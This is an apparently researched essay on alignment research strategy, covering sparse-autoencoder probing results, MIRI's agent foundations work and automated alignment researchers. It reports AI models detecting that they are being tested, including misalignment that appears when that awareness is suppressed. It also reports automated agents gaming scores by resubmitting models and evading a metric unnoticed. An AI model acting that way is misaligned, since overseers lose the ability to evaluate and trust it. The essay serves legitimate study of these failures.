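An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked into why. When they let SAE probes use every word of a text, the SAE probes' win rate rose to 19.6%. When they gave ordinary probes a good way to do the same, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative, which was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

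Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of data but clearly worse on new kinds. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

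They also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these did worse on the new data too. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, much as the one in the example left out tax.

The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had "over-invested" in them. It based this decision on all the negative results, not just its own. The evidence is slightly less independent than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also worked on the probing study. But both had helped build Gemma Scope, so they had little reason to want it to fail.

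### Finding things nobody thought to look for

All three comparisons began with a concept that the researchers had already chosen. That suits an ordinary probe, which needs labelled examples of the concept it detects. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should instead use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. An SAE learns its features without labelled examples, so researchers can use it to find explanations that nobody had thought of.

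In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that OpenAI had trained to give bad health advice and that had started misbehaving in other ways. They compared good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference. They then did the same with a second model, which agreed with users when it shouldn't have.

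The same feature ranked highest in both cases. It was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate agreement by 40%. These steering tests suggest that the feature helps cause the bad behaviour and does not only accompany it. A probe for bad health advice would probably not have revealed this connection.

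Researchers also use SAEs and related networks to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model produces an answer. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse. After a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line.

Showing that a model uses a particular circuit is harder than it looks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which editing a model's activations changed its answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. An edit can therefore work as intended even though the explanation behind it is wrong.

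Anthropic now uses SAEs when it examines models before release. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview two months later, Anthropic's researchers looked at features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work.

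SAEs are still awkward to use. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them valuable for studying worrying behaviour, but point out that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. They averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation before training the SAE. A language model rated the new features as describing a turn more completely 77% of the time, but they were worse for telling one turn from nine others (74% accuracy, compared with 95%).

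### Judging interpretability by measurable tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team drew on its experience with SAEs to recommend that more researchers give up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as it had done. It advised them to choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in existing tests but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers weakened the pattern of activity associated with being tested, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best results came from a pattern taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on finding cleaner concepts.

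Google DeepMind acknowledges that a task can also become a bad target. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching a model that writes "I should lie now" and still miss every lie the model plans carefully. The team therefore recommends checking often whether the task still represents the real goal.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this way of choosing research discourages important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Rohin Shah, another member of the DeepMind team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. They were partly disagreeing about how hard alignment is. Looking for modest improvements makes sense if they can greatly reduce the risk, but much less sense if only a deep theory can.

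Four days after the DeepMind article, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argued for trying to understand networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao expects future systems to be very different from today's, and argues that researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Gao also denies that ambitious research lacks feedback, since researchers can, for example, replace a feature's real activity with what their explanation predicts and measure how much worse the model performs. By the strictest measures, every current technique scores zero, so there is plenty of room to improve.

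One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Gao's best results come from small models trained to be easy to understand, though Gao thinks researchers could extend the techniques to existing models.

Measurable tasks are better for catching mistakes than for predicting which method will eventually be best. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. That is sensible, but neural networks would have failed a similar test for decades, until suitable chips became available.

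### Where the method stands in 2026

Google DeepMind was still releasing SAEs in December 2025, when it published Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* reports that this involved training more than a trillion parameters in total and storing about 110 petabytes of data. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team still gives basic SAE research a low priority but hopes others will find the tools useful. It also says that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, will switch its teaching material to Gemma Scope 2.

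Lamsiyah and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 138 studies finds that the usefulness of SAEs depends heavily on the task and on what researchers compare them with. In one test of getting a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

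SAEs also have a new rival for discovering unknown concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they sometimes include details that are plainly false. Kantamneni, who had led the negative study of SAE probes, was one of the method's main developers.

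### Whether the field corrected itself

Ease of use clearly helped SAEs spread, but difference in means and ordinary probes are simpler, take less compute, and did better in most of the comparisons. SAEs attracted researchers because they seemed to offer much more, perhaps even a complete account of a model's concepts, which was a good reason to pursue them in 2023. Researchers could then score new designs quickly, which made it easy to keep improving SAEs without finding out whether they were useful.

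That delay was probably avoidable. Researchers had both SAEs and ordinary probes by late 2023, and a comparison on a few dozen datasets would not have been expensive. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, it was a small third-degree error, and some researchers lost perhaps a year to it.

Interpretability research seems able to move on from its tools. Google DeepMind changed course about 18 months after the first papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), much faster than similar changes in nuclear power or genetics. Some of the people who had built the tools tested them, published the negative results and moved to other work. Anthropic and OpenAI kept using SAEs, but mainly to investigate behaviour they couldn't explain, where the negative results matter less.

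It is harder to tell what happened among students and smaller groups. Free SAEs still make some projects much easier than others, and a course built around them will teach more people to use them. But nobody seems to have counted how many researchers stopped working on SAEs after March 2025, or how many later studies compared SAEs with a strong baseline. Gemma Scope 2 could keep people working on SAEs out of convenience, or let them test the method properly with little effort.

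The correction also depended on having tasks with known answers. Smith and colleagues knew which requests were harmful, so they could see that ordinary probes were better at detecting them. Researchers have no comparable set of labelled examples for deception by a system far more capable than today's, and an SAE that missed such deception might still have excellent scores.

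## Agent foundations and the loss of researchers from slow work

Google DeepMind's researchers moved away from sparse autoencoders because they could test the technique against simpler methods. Very few such tests are possible in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and agency are. A researcher can spend years on it without learning whether it will help to align a real system. The best-known organization in the field was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and parted ways with the team working on it in 2024.

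### Reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) compared the theory of intelligent agents to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligent agents before anyone built a dangerous one.

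Some agent foundations research starts from a 1964 proposal by Ray Solomonoff. An agent sees a string of 0s and 1s from its environment and has to predict what comes next. It considers every computer program that could have produced the string so far and gives shorter programs more weight, usually 2⁻ⁿ for a program n bits long. Suppose only two programs fit the string, a 10-bit one that continues with 0 and a 13-bit one that continues with 1. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so the agent gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

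Solomonoff's agent is outside its environment and only receives signals from it. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world that the system has to predict. It can't hold a complete model of that world, because the model would have to include the system and the model itself. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds could contain a given agent, how to decide which of those worlds are simplest, and how to score the agent's performance. They called this problem naturalized induction and didn't have a solution.

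An agent inside the world also has trouble working out what would happen if it acted differently. Suppose two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The copies must make the same choice, so either both get 3 or both get 1, and cooperating is better. Standard reasoning leads to defecting instead, because it holds the other player's choice fixed, and defecting scores more whichever choice that is.

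The agent's best choice is less clear if the other program makes the same choice only 98% of the time. If the agent assumes this figure holds whatever it does, it can expect 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 from cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08 from defecting. But Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for when this kind of reasoning is valid. They thought the question would matter in practice, because AI systems will deal with people and programs that try to predict the systems' behavior.

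### Logical induction

Another problem on their list was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised a "major breakthrough" on this problem. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published it that September and called it logical induction.

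"Logical Induction" describes a hypothetical market in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out true and nothing if it turns out false, so its price acts as a probability. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

For example, suppose traders can bet on whether each of 1,000 distant digits of π is a 7, and every share costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader who buys one share for each digit spends $50. About 100 of the digits will be 7s, so the trader gets back about $100. By repeating this with later digits, the trader could keep making money forever, so a logical inductor can't keep its prices at 5 cents. They have to approach 10 cents, unless there is an efficient way to find a pattern in the digits.

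Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition, and that its probabilities become consistent with one another over time. This was an advance on a problem that had lacked a good definition. However, the program is much too slow to use, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. The proof also doesn't settle how an agent should reason about its own copies.

### MIRI's changes of direction

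Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided the assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

MIRI announced its agent foundations programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), with supporting papers on six problems. A revised version of the main paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explains how Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics. They wanted problems that few other people were working on, that would help with alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They also wanted tractable problems, meaning ones concrete enough for immediate progress,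 so tractability partly determined the choice of problems even in agent foundations. Much of the agenda was about how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, because most of the tractable questions were on that topic.

In 2016, MIRI began spending about half its research time on a second agenda, on machine learning. The next year, its main focus became a largely unpublished project to find new foundations for AI that didn't depend on the usual way of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't easily find out either, because most of the work was private.

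This was not a judgment on agent foundations, which had continued alongside the project. The same update praised infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering, as is the case for an agent too small to model the whole world.

Lack of money doesn't explain the change in 2020. That year MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and about $2 million from others, and it didn't hold its usual winter fundraiser. Soares said the work was going too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

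MIRI later gave the same reason for ending its support for agent foundations. It had kept the team at the same size in 2021 and 2022. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until artificial general intelligence. MIRI then made policy and public communication its priorities, and called for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In its June 2024 newsletter, it announced that the agent foundations team would leave because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

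One reader asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor this research if it wanted a halt, since a halt is useful only if people use the extra time. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, had already disagreed with the move towards policy, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research in the longer term.

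In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), team member Abram Demski reports that discussions about the decision took up much of the time for research in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and a job search. After more than a month without a job, Demski still had no funding.

### Wentworth's argument about selection

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks researchers throughout the field tend to move away from hard problems. He says most are "streetlighting", like the drunk who searches where the light is better.

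He imagines two newcomers with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. Bob has clearly made progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether that progress will help humanity survive.

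This selection can change a field even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one, and nobody switches. Each year, 40% of those on the hard problem leave the field, compared with 10% of those on the easy one. After three years, about 11 people remain on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one, so more than three quarters of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem.

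Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. The numbers in the example would be the same if the hard problem were hopeless and the 39 people who gave up on it were right to. The selection argument therefore explains how ease could shape a field, but it is not evidence that the field has made a mistake.

His choice of examples is also questionable. The few specialists who rated both problems for O'Brien and colleagues gave them similar scores, which doesn't suggest that Alice chose a much harder or more important problem than Bob. Debate is itself a harder option than RLHF.

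### The argument about flinching

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because many newcomers seem to avoid hard problems from the start. In another example, Carol is studying how to get a model to report what it knows. She notices that an AI could tamper with its sensors. In an extreme case, people would see nothing wrong, so they couldn't find the problem by testing or train the AI to stop. Carol wonders whether she could do without accurate sensors, but she can't see where to start, so she flinches and goes back to something easier.

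According to Wentworth, the researcher then finds a justification for her work. She may add an assumption that makes the problem easier, say that her work is only a small step, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part. Most often, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Wentworth blames the way the field recruits, especially through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. He thinks most of the students they attract don't know enough mathematics and science to see a way into the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and help them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

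### Replies to Wentworth

About a year later, reviewers on the forum LessWrong disagreed sharply about the post. One gave it −4 points and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". On this view, Bob is right to work on something he can improve, just as a laboratory may be right to choose the cheaper of two projects. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, but agreed that companies have an incentive to believe alignment is easy.

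Another complaint was about "armchair psychologizing", or guessing at the mental failings that make other people disagree. Wentworth had apologised in advance for doing this and admitted it was unfair to the people concerned. The bigger problem is that the flinching argument is almost impossible to refute. Wentworth says people who flinch will always find a rationalisation, so nothing Carol says in defence of her work can count against his explanation. A critic could equally accuse theorists of flinching from experiments that might show their mathematics to be irrelevant.

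Reviewers also objected that the post assumes what it should prove. Wentworth says he takes widespread streetlighting as given, and links to earlier essays that argue for it. That is a reasonable way to keep a post short, but readers unconvinced by those essays have no reason to accept his diagnosis. In the comments, Leo Gao pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. A field can therefore make progress even if Wentworth is right about most of the people in it.

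A more favourable reviewer gave the post +4 and found its account of flinching insightful. This reviewer still thought people with good judgement could do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity, without always aiming directly at the hardest problem.

### MIRI's isolation and pessimism

MIRI's own publication policy may explain part of the decline. In 2018 it announced it would keep its new research private by default, and in 2020 it said its published work wasn't representative of the rest. This may have helped its staff concentrate, but it gave outsiders little to build on. A newcomer could read a paper about RLHF and try to improve the method, but couldn't do the same with an unpublished project.

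MIRI's pessimism probably discouraged people too. If the organisation best known for agent foundations doubts that the work can succeed in time, a student has a reason to choose something else. MIRI was also pessimistic about nearly every alternative, so it didn't simply abandon hard work for easier research. Like Alice, MIRI made too little progress and moved to governance, but nobody there seems to have been tempted by Bob's quick results.

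*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives some of the reasons for this outlook. It argues that researchers trying to understand AI systems well enough to align them will probably learn how to make them more capable first. Without a mature theory of how artificial minds work, officials will also struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones. Even a good theory might fail the first time it matters. Newton's theory of motion made excellent predictions for centuries, but a spacecraft sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss if its course were calculated with that theory. This problem is serious for agent foundations as well as for RLHF, because mathematicians can prove a theorem without showing that its assumptions describe a real machine.

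### Telling selection from sound judgement

Whether someone should leave a slow project depends heavily on how much time they think is left before highly capable AI arrives. Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of working if its researchers get 15 years. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will take longer than that should put the theory's chance of success in time at 6%, while someone who sees a 90% chance should put it at 18%. In MIRI's 2023 poll, most researchers forecast less than ten years, but one forecast 52. Two people there could therefore have agreed about the mathematics and still disagreed about whether to continue.

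It would help to know what people believed when they left. If Alice still thinks her old problem is the most important one and says she left because her grant ran out, this supports Wentworth's selection argument. If she now thinks the problem is insoluble or there isn't enough time, her departure looks more like a judgement. People can invent reasons afterwards, so researchers would ideally write down at the start what would make them stop.

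A funder could also run an experiment, giving five-year or one-year grants at random to similar applicants who want to work on hard problems. If more of the researchers with five-year grants stayed and did work that outside experts valued, short grants had probably been driving good people away. If both groups left at the same rate, the difficulty of the work would be a better explanation. Even if the experts misjudged which results were valuable, the funder would learn whether job security kept people in the field.

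Its leaders' judgement explains MIRI's history better than selection by funders does, at least until 2024. MIRI had years of support, and its leaders gave a consistent reason for stopping. They may have been wrong about the deadline, but they weren't rewarded for choosing easier research. Demski's search for money fits Wentworth's account better, because by then a researcher who wanted to continue had to persuade new funders.

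### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's team members planned to continue as independent researchers. In the discussion of the June 2024 newsletter, a supporter who was helping them look for a legal and financial home expected most of them to find one. They had no agreed leader or research agenda at that point, which some people thought was healthy because each researcher could follow their own ideas. Other theorists meet at ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth considers one of the few places where people make progress on the hardest problems. The reviewer who gave his post −4 thought that the field, including many agent foundations approaches, was growing every year. However, nobody seems to have published a count of the people or money involved.

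Opinions about the results are still divided. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee said the agent foundations team was a "slam dunk" at the time and thought many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

MIRI had hoped to use agent foundations to develop a theory of intelligence and build a new kind of AI from it. In his essay *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo instead wants to use such a theory to align the neural networks that companies are already building. This would not require replacing the whole technology, but someone would still have to connect the mathematics to a trained network.

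Some replies to Ngo's earlier essay, a retrospective of AI alignment, were more sceptical about agent foundations. One early contributor to the field sees little connection between it and current AI systems, and thinks of it as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter suspects that intelligence is too complicated for a simple theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that a subject can look messy just because nobody understands it yet, and someone else pointed out that only a few people have ever seriously tried to find such a theory.

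If interest returns, new researchers can start from logical induction and the other published results. It will be harder to recover what MIRI learned from its private project, or to bring back experienced people who have found other careers.

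## Automated alignment research and its need for quick scores

Losing experienced researchers would matter less if AI could do their work. AI agents already do some alignment research by proposing a method, testing it, reading the score and trying again. This works best when a program can calculate the score quickly, which is rarely possible in agent foundations.

### How an automated researcher works

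In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The strong model should learn the task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The agents tried to raise a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

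PGR = (method's result − weak model's result) / (best result − weak model's result)

The best result comes from training the strong model on correct answers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the best result is 80%. If a method brings the strong model to 75%, it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents working in parallel reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

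The agents could make fast progress because the experimenters had the correct answers and could score every attempt against them. Nobody will have correct answers for a system whose work humans can't judge, so a method that scores 0.97 in this experiment might still not work on such a system.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 by Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues, applied the same approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. The agents trained small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

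| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive action to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
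| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
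| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent wrote a short paper about its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model, and the agent shared the result with the others.

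Three to five benchmarks contributed to each score. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The program combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the three gaps therefore scores 0, while one that closes 0.4 of each scores 0.4. An ordinary average would have favoured the first method. The program also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

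The agents found methods that improved the score for all ten failures. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The approach therefore depends on people having already built several good tests of the same failure.

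The study also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it, and the resulting model scored 65% in an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself. The study didn't test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

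### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas covering seven alignment failures from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

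The agents had a large advantage because the researchers never saw a score and so couldn't improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen that result would presumably have revised the idea. The agents' figure is also exaggerated, because it was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either.

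A second experiment is better evidence that the agents didn't need human guidance on these problems. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

A monitoring system caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, but this depended on a monitor designed to look for such cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well and still missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric.

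### Judging which research is worth doing

People had chosen the problem in all of these experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), also published in August 2026, tested whether AI models could help with that choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The finished test contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

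The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%.

Each label is one researcher's opinion of two proposals. That researcher had discussed the proposals with a colleague, reported strong confidence and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues got the 77% figure by comparing these labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. So 77% is how often researchers agree about pairs that one of them found easy to judge. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, when the pairs weren't limited to easier ones. The labels also don't show which proposal would have led to better research.

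The sample is small. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 70% for Fable 5's score, which is based on 92 pairs, and about 68% to 86% for the human estimate, which is based on 85. The real uncertainty is greater, because one proposal can appear in as many as ten pairs. Researchers probably agree with one another more than Fable 5 agrees with them, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

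None of the other 18 models that Baig and colleagues tested clearly did better than guessing. The lowest scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score under 45% about one time in six, so a low score doesn't necessarily reflect consistently bad judgement. Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting, and it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

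Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the models gave too much weight to how well it answered, even though their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

The human judgements could be better too. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 21% of the disagreements to differences over importance, tractability and novelty, or over how to weigh them. They attributed another 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. More time might not settle either kind of disagreement.

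Models do much better when they have a clear target. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research and development problems, each with a score, and had them design experiments for another AI to carry out. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for its advantage runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so it was probably better than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. The test doesn't measure the ability to choose interesting problems, which Sherburn also counts as part of research taste.

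### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. People can check empirical research much as they check normal science, by examining the data and repeating the experiments. Conceptual research, which includes arguments about how future systems might fail and much of agent foundations, is harder to evaluate.

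In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith argues that we can't leave alignment to human researchers alone, because the problem may need a lot of work quickly and they are slow and few. He suggests using automated empirical research to develop better ways of evaluating AI work, which could then help with conceptual alignment research. Some of these methods would examine the work itself, perhaps with help from other AIs, while others would examine the system that produced it, for example by studying how its training generalises or what happens inside it.

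For this plan to work, evaluation methods that succeed on problems with known answers must also succeed on problems without them. Bowkis and colleagues explain that if they don't, automated research might produce a convincing case that the next AI system is safe, with a serious error that neither people nor AIs notice, even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work. Suppose a thousand agents all wrongly assume that a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. Their reports would support one another, which would look like strong evidence. Failing to find any solution would be safer, because people would know they had failed.

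The results from *TASTE* suggest that Carlsmith's distinction also applies within empirical research. All the proposals in the test were for experiments whose results people could check, but researchers still disagreed about which were worth running. An agent can be very good at running an experiment without knowing whether anyone needs the result.

### Whether automation will narrow research or widen it

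One prediction is that automation will pull alignment research further towards problems that are easy to measure. The problems chosen so far support this. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks existed for them, and contrasted them with harder problems such as getting a model to report what it knows. They acknowledge that an agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

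Slow tests are a similar obstacle. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for a week, the agent can't test even one solution in those 48 hours.

The agents also favoured methods that were already popular. For power seeking, 95% of their proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on an influential earlier paper. If a method became popular because people found it easy, agents that learn from the literature could therefore make it even more popular. But for jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation when it scored better. Exploring a wider range of ideas wasn't associated with better scores, so converging may not have lowered the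 agents' scores on these benchmarks.

The opposite prediction is that automation will make difficult methods cheap enough to try. An agent in this study cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. In the cost-benefit formula for pursuit-worthiness, a lower cost can make a project worthwhile even if its chance of success stays the same.

There is also some evidence for this prediction. Weak-to-strong training is a small version of a hard alignment problem, and agents made rapid progress on it once researchers found a way to score it. Agents can also try less familiar methods when told to. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods did at least as well on the main benchmarks. In the simulated conversations, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.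 At Arcadia Impact, one project went surprisingly well although the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which suggests they can sometimes do useful work without a score to improve. That is only one case, and none of these experiments tried anything as demanding as building a theory of agency.

Both predictions could be right. Suppose two methods each need 300 hours of programming and experiments. A program can score the first, but the second also needs 100 hours of expert judgement. Agents work as fast as people in this example, which leaves out the cost of computer chips.

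| | Method scored by a program | Method that needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Agents do the programming and experiments | $1,200 | $16,200 |

The second method has become much cheaper to try, but it now costs more than 13 times as much as the first, up from a third more. A laboratory that simply wants as many results as possible for its money therefore has a stronger reason than before to choose problems that a program can score.

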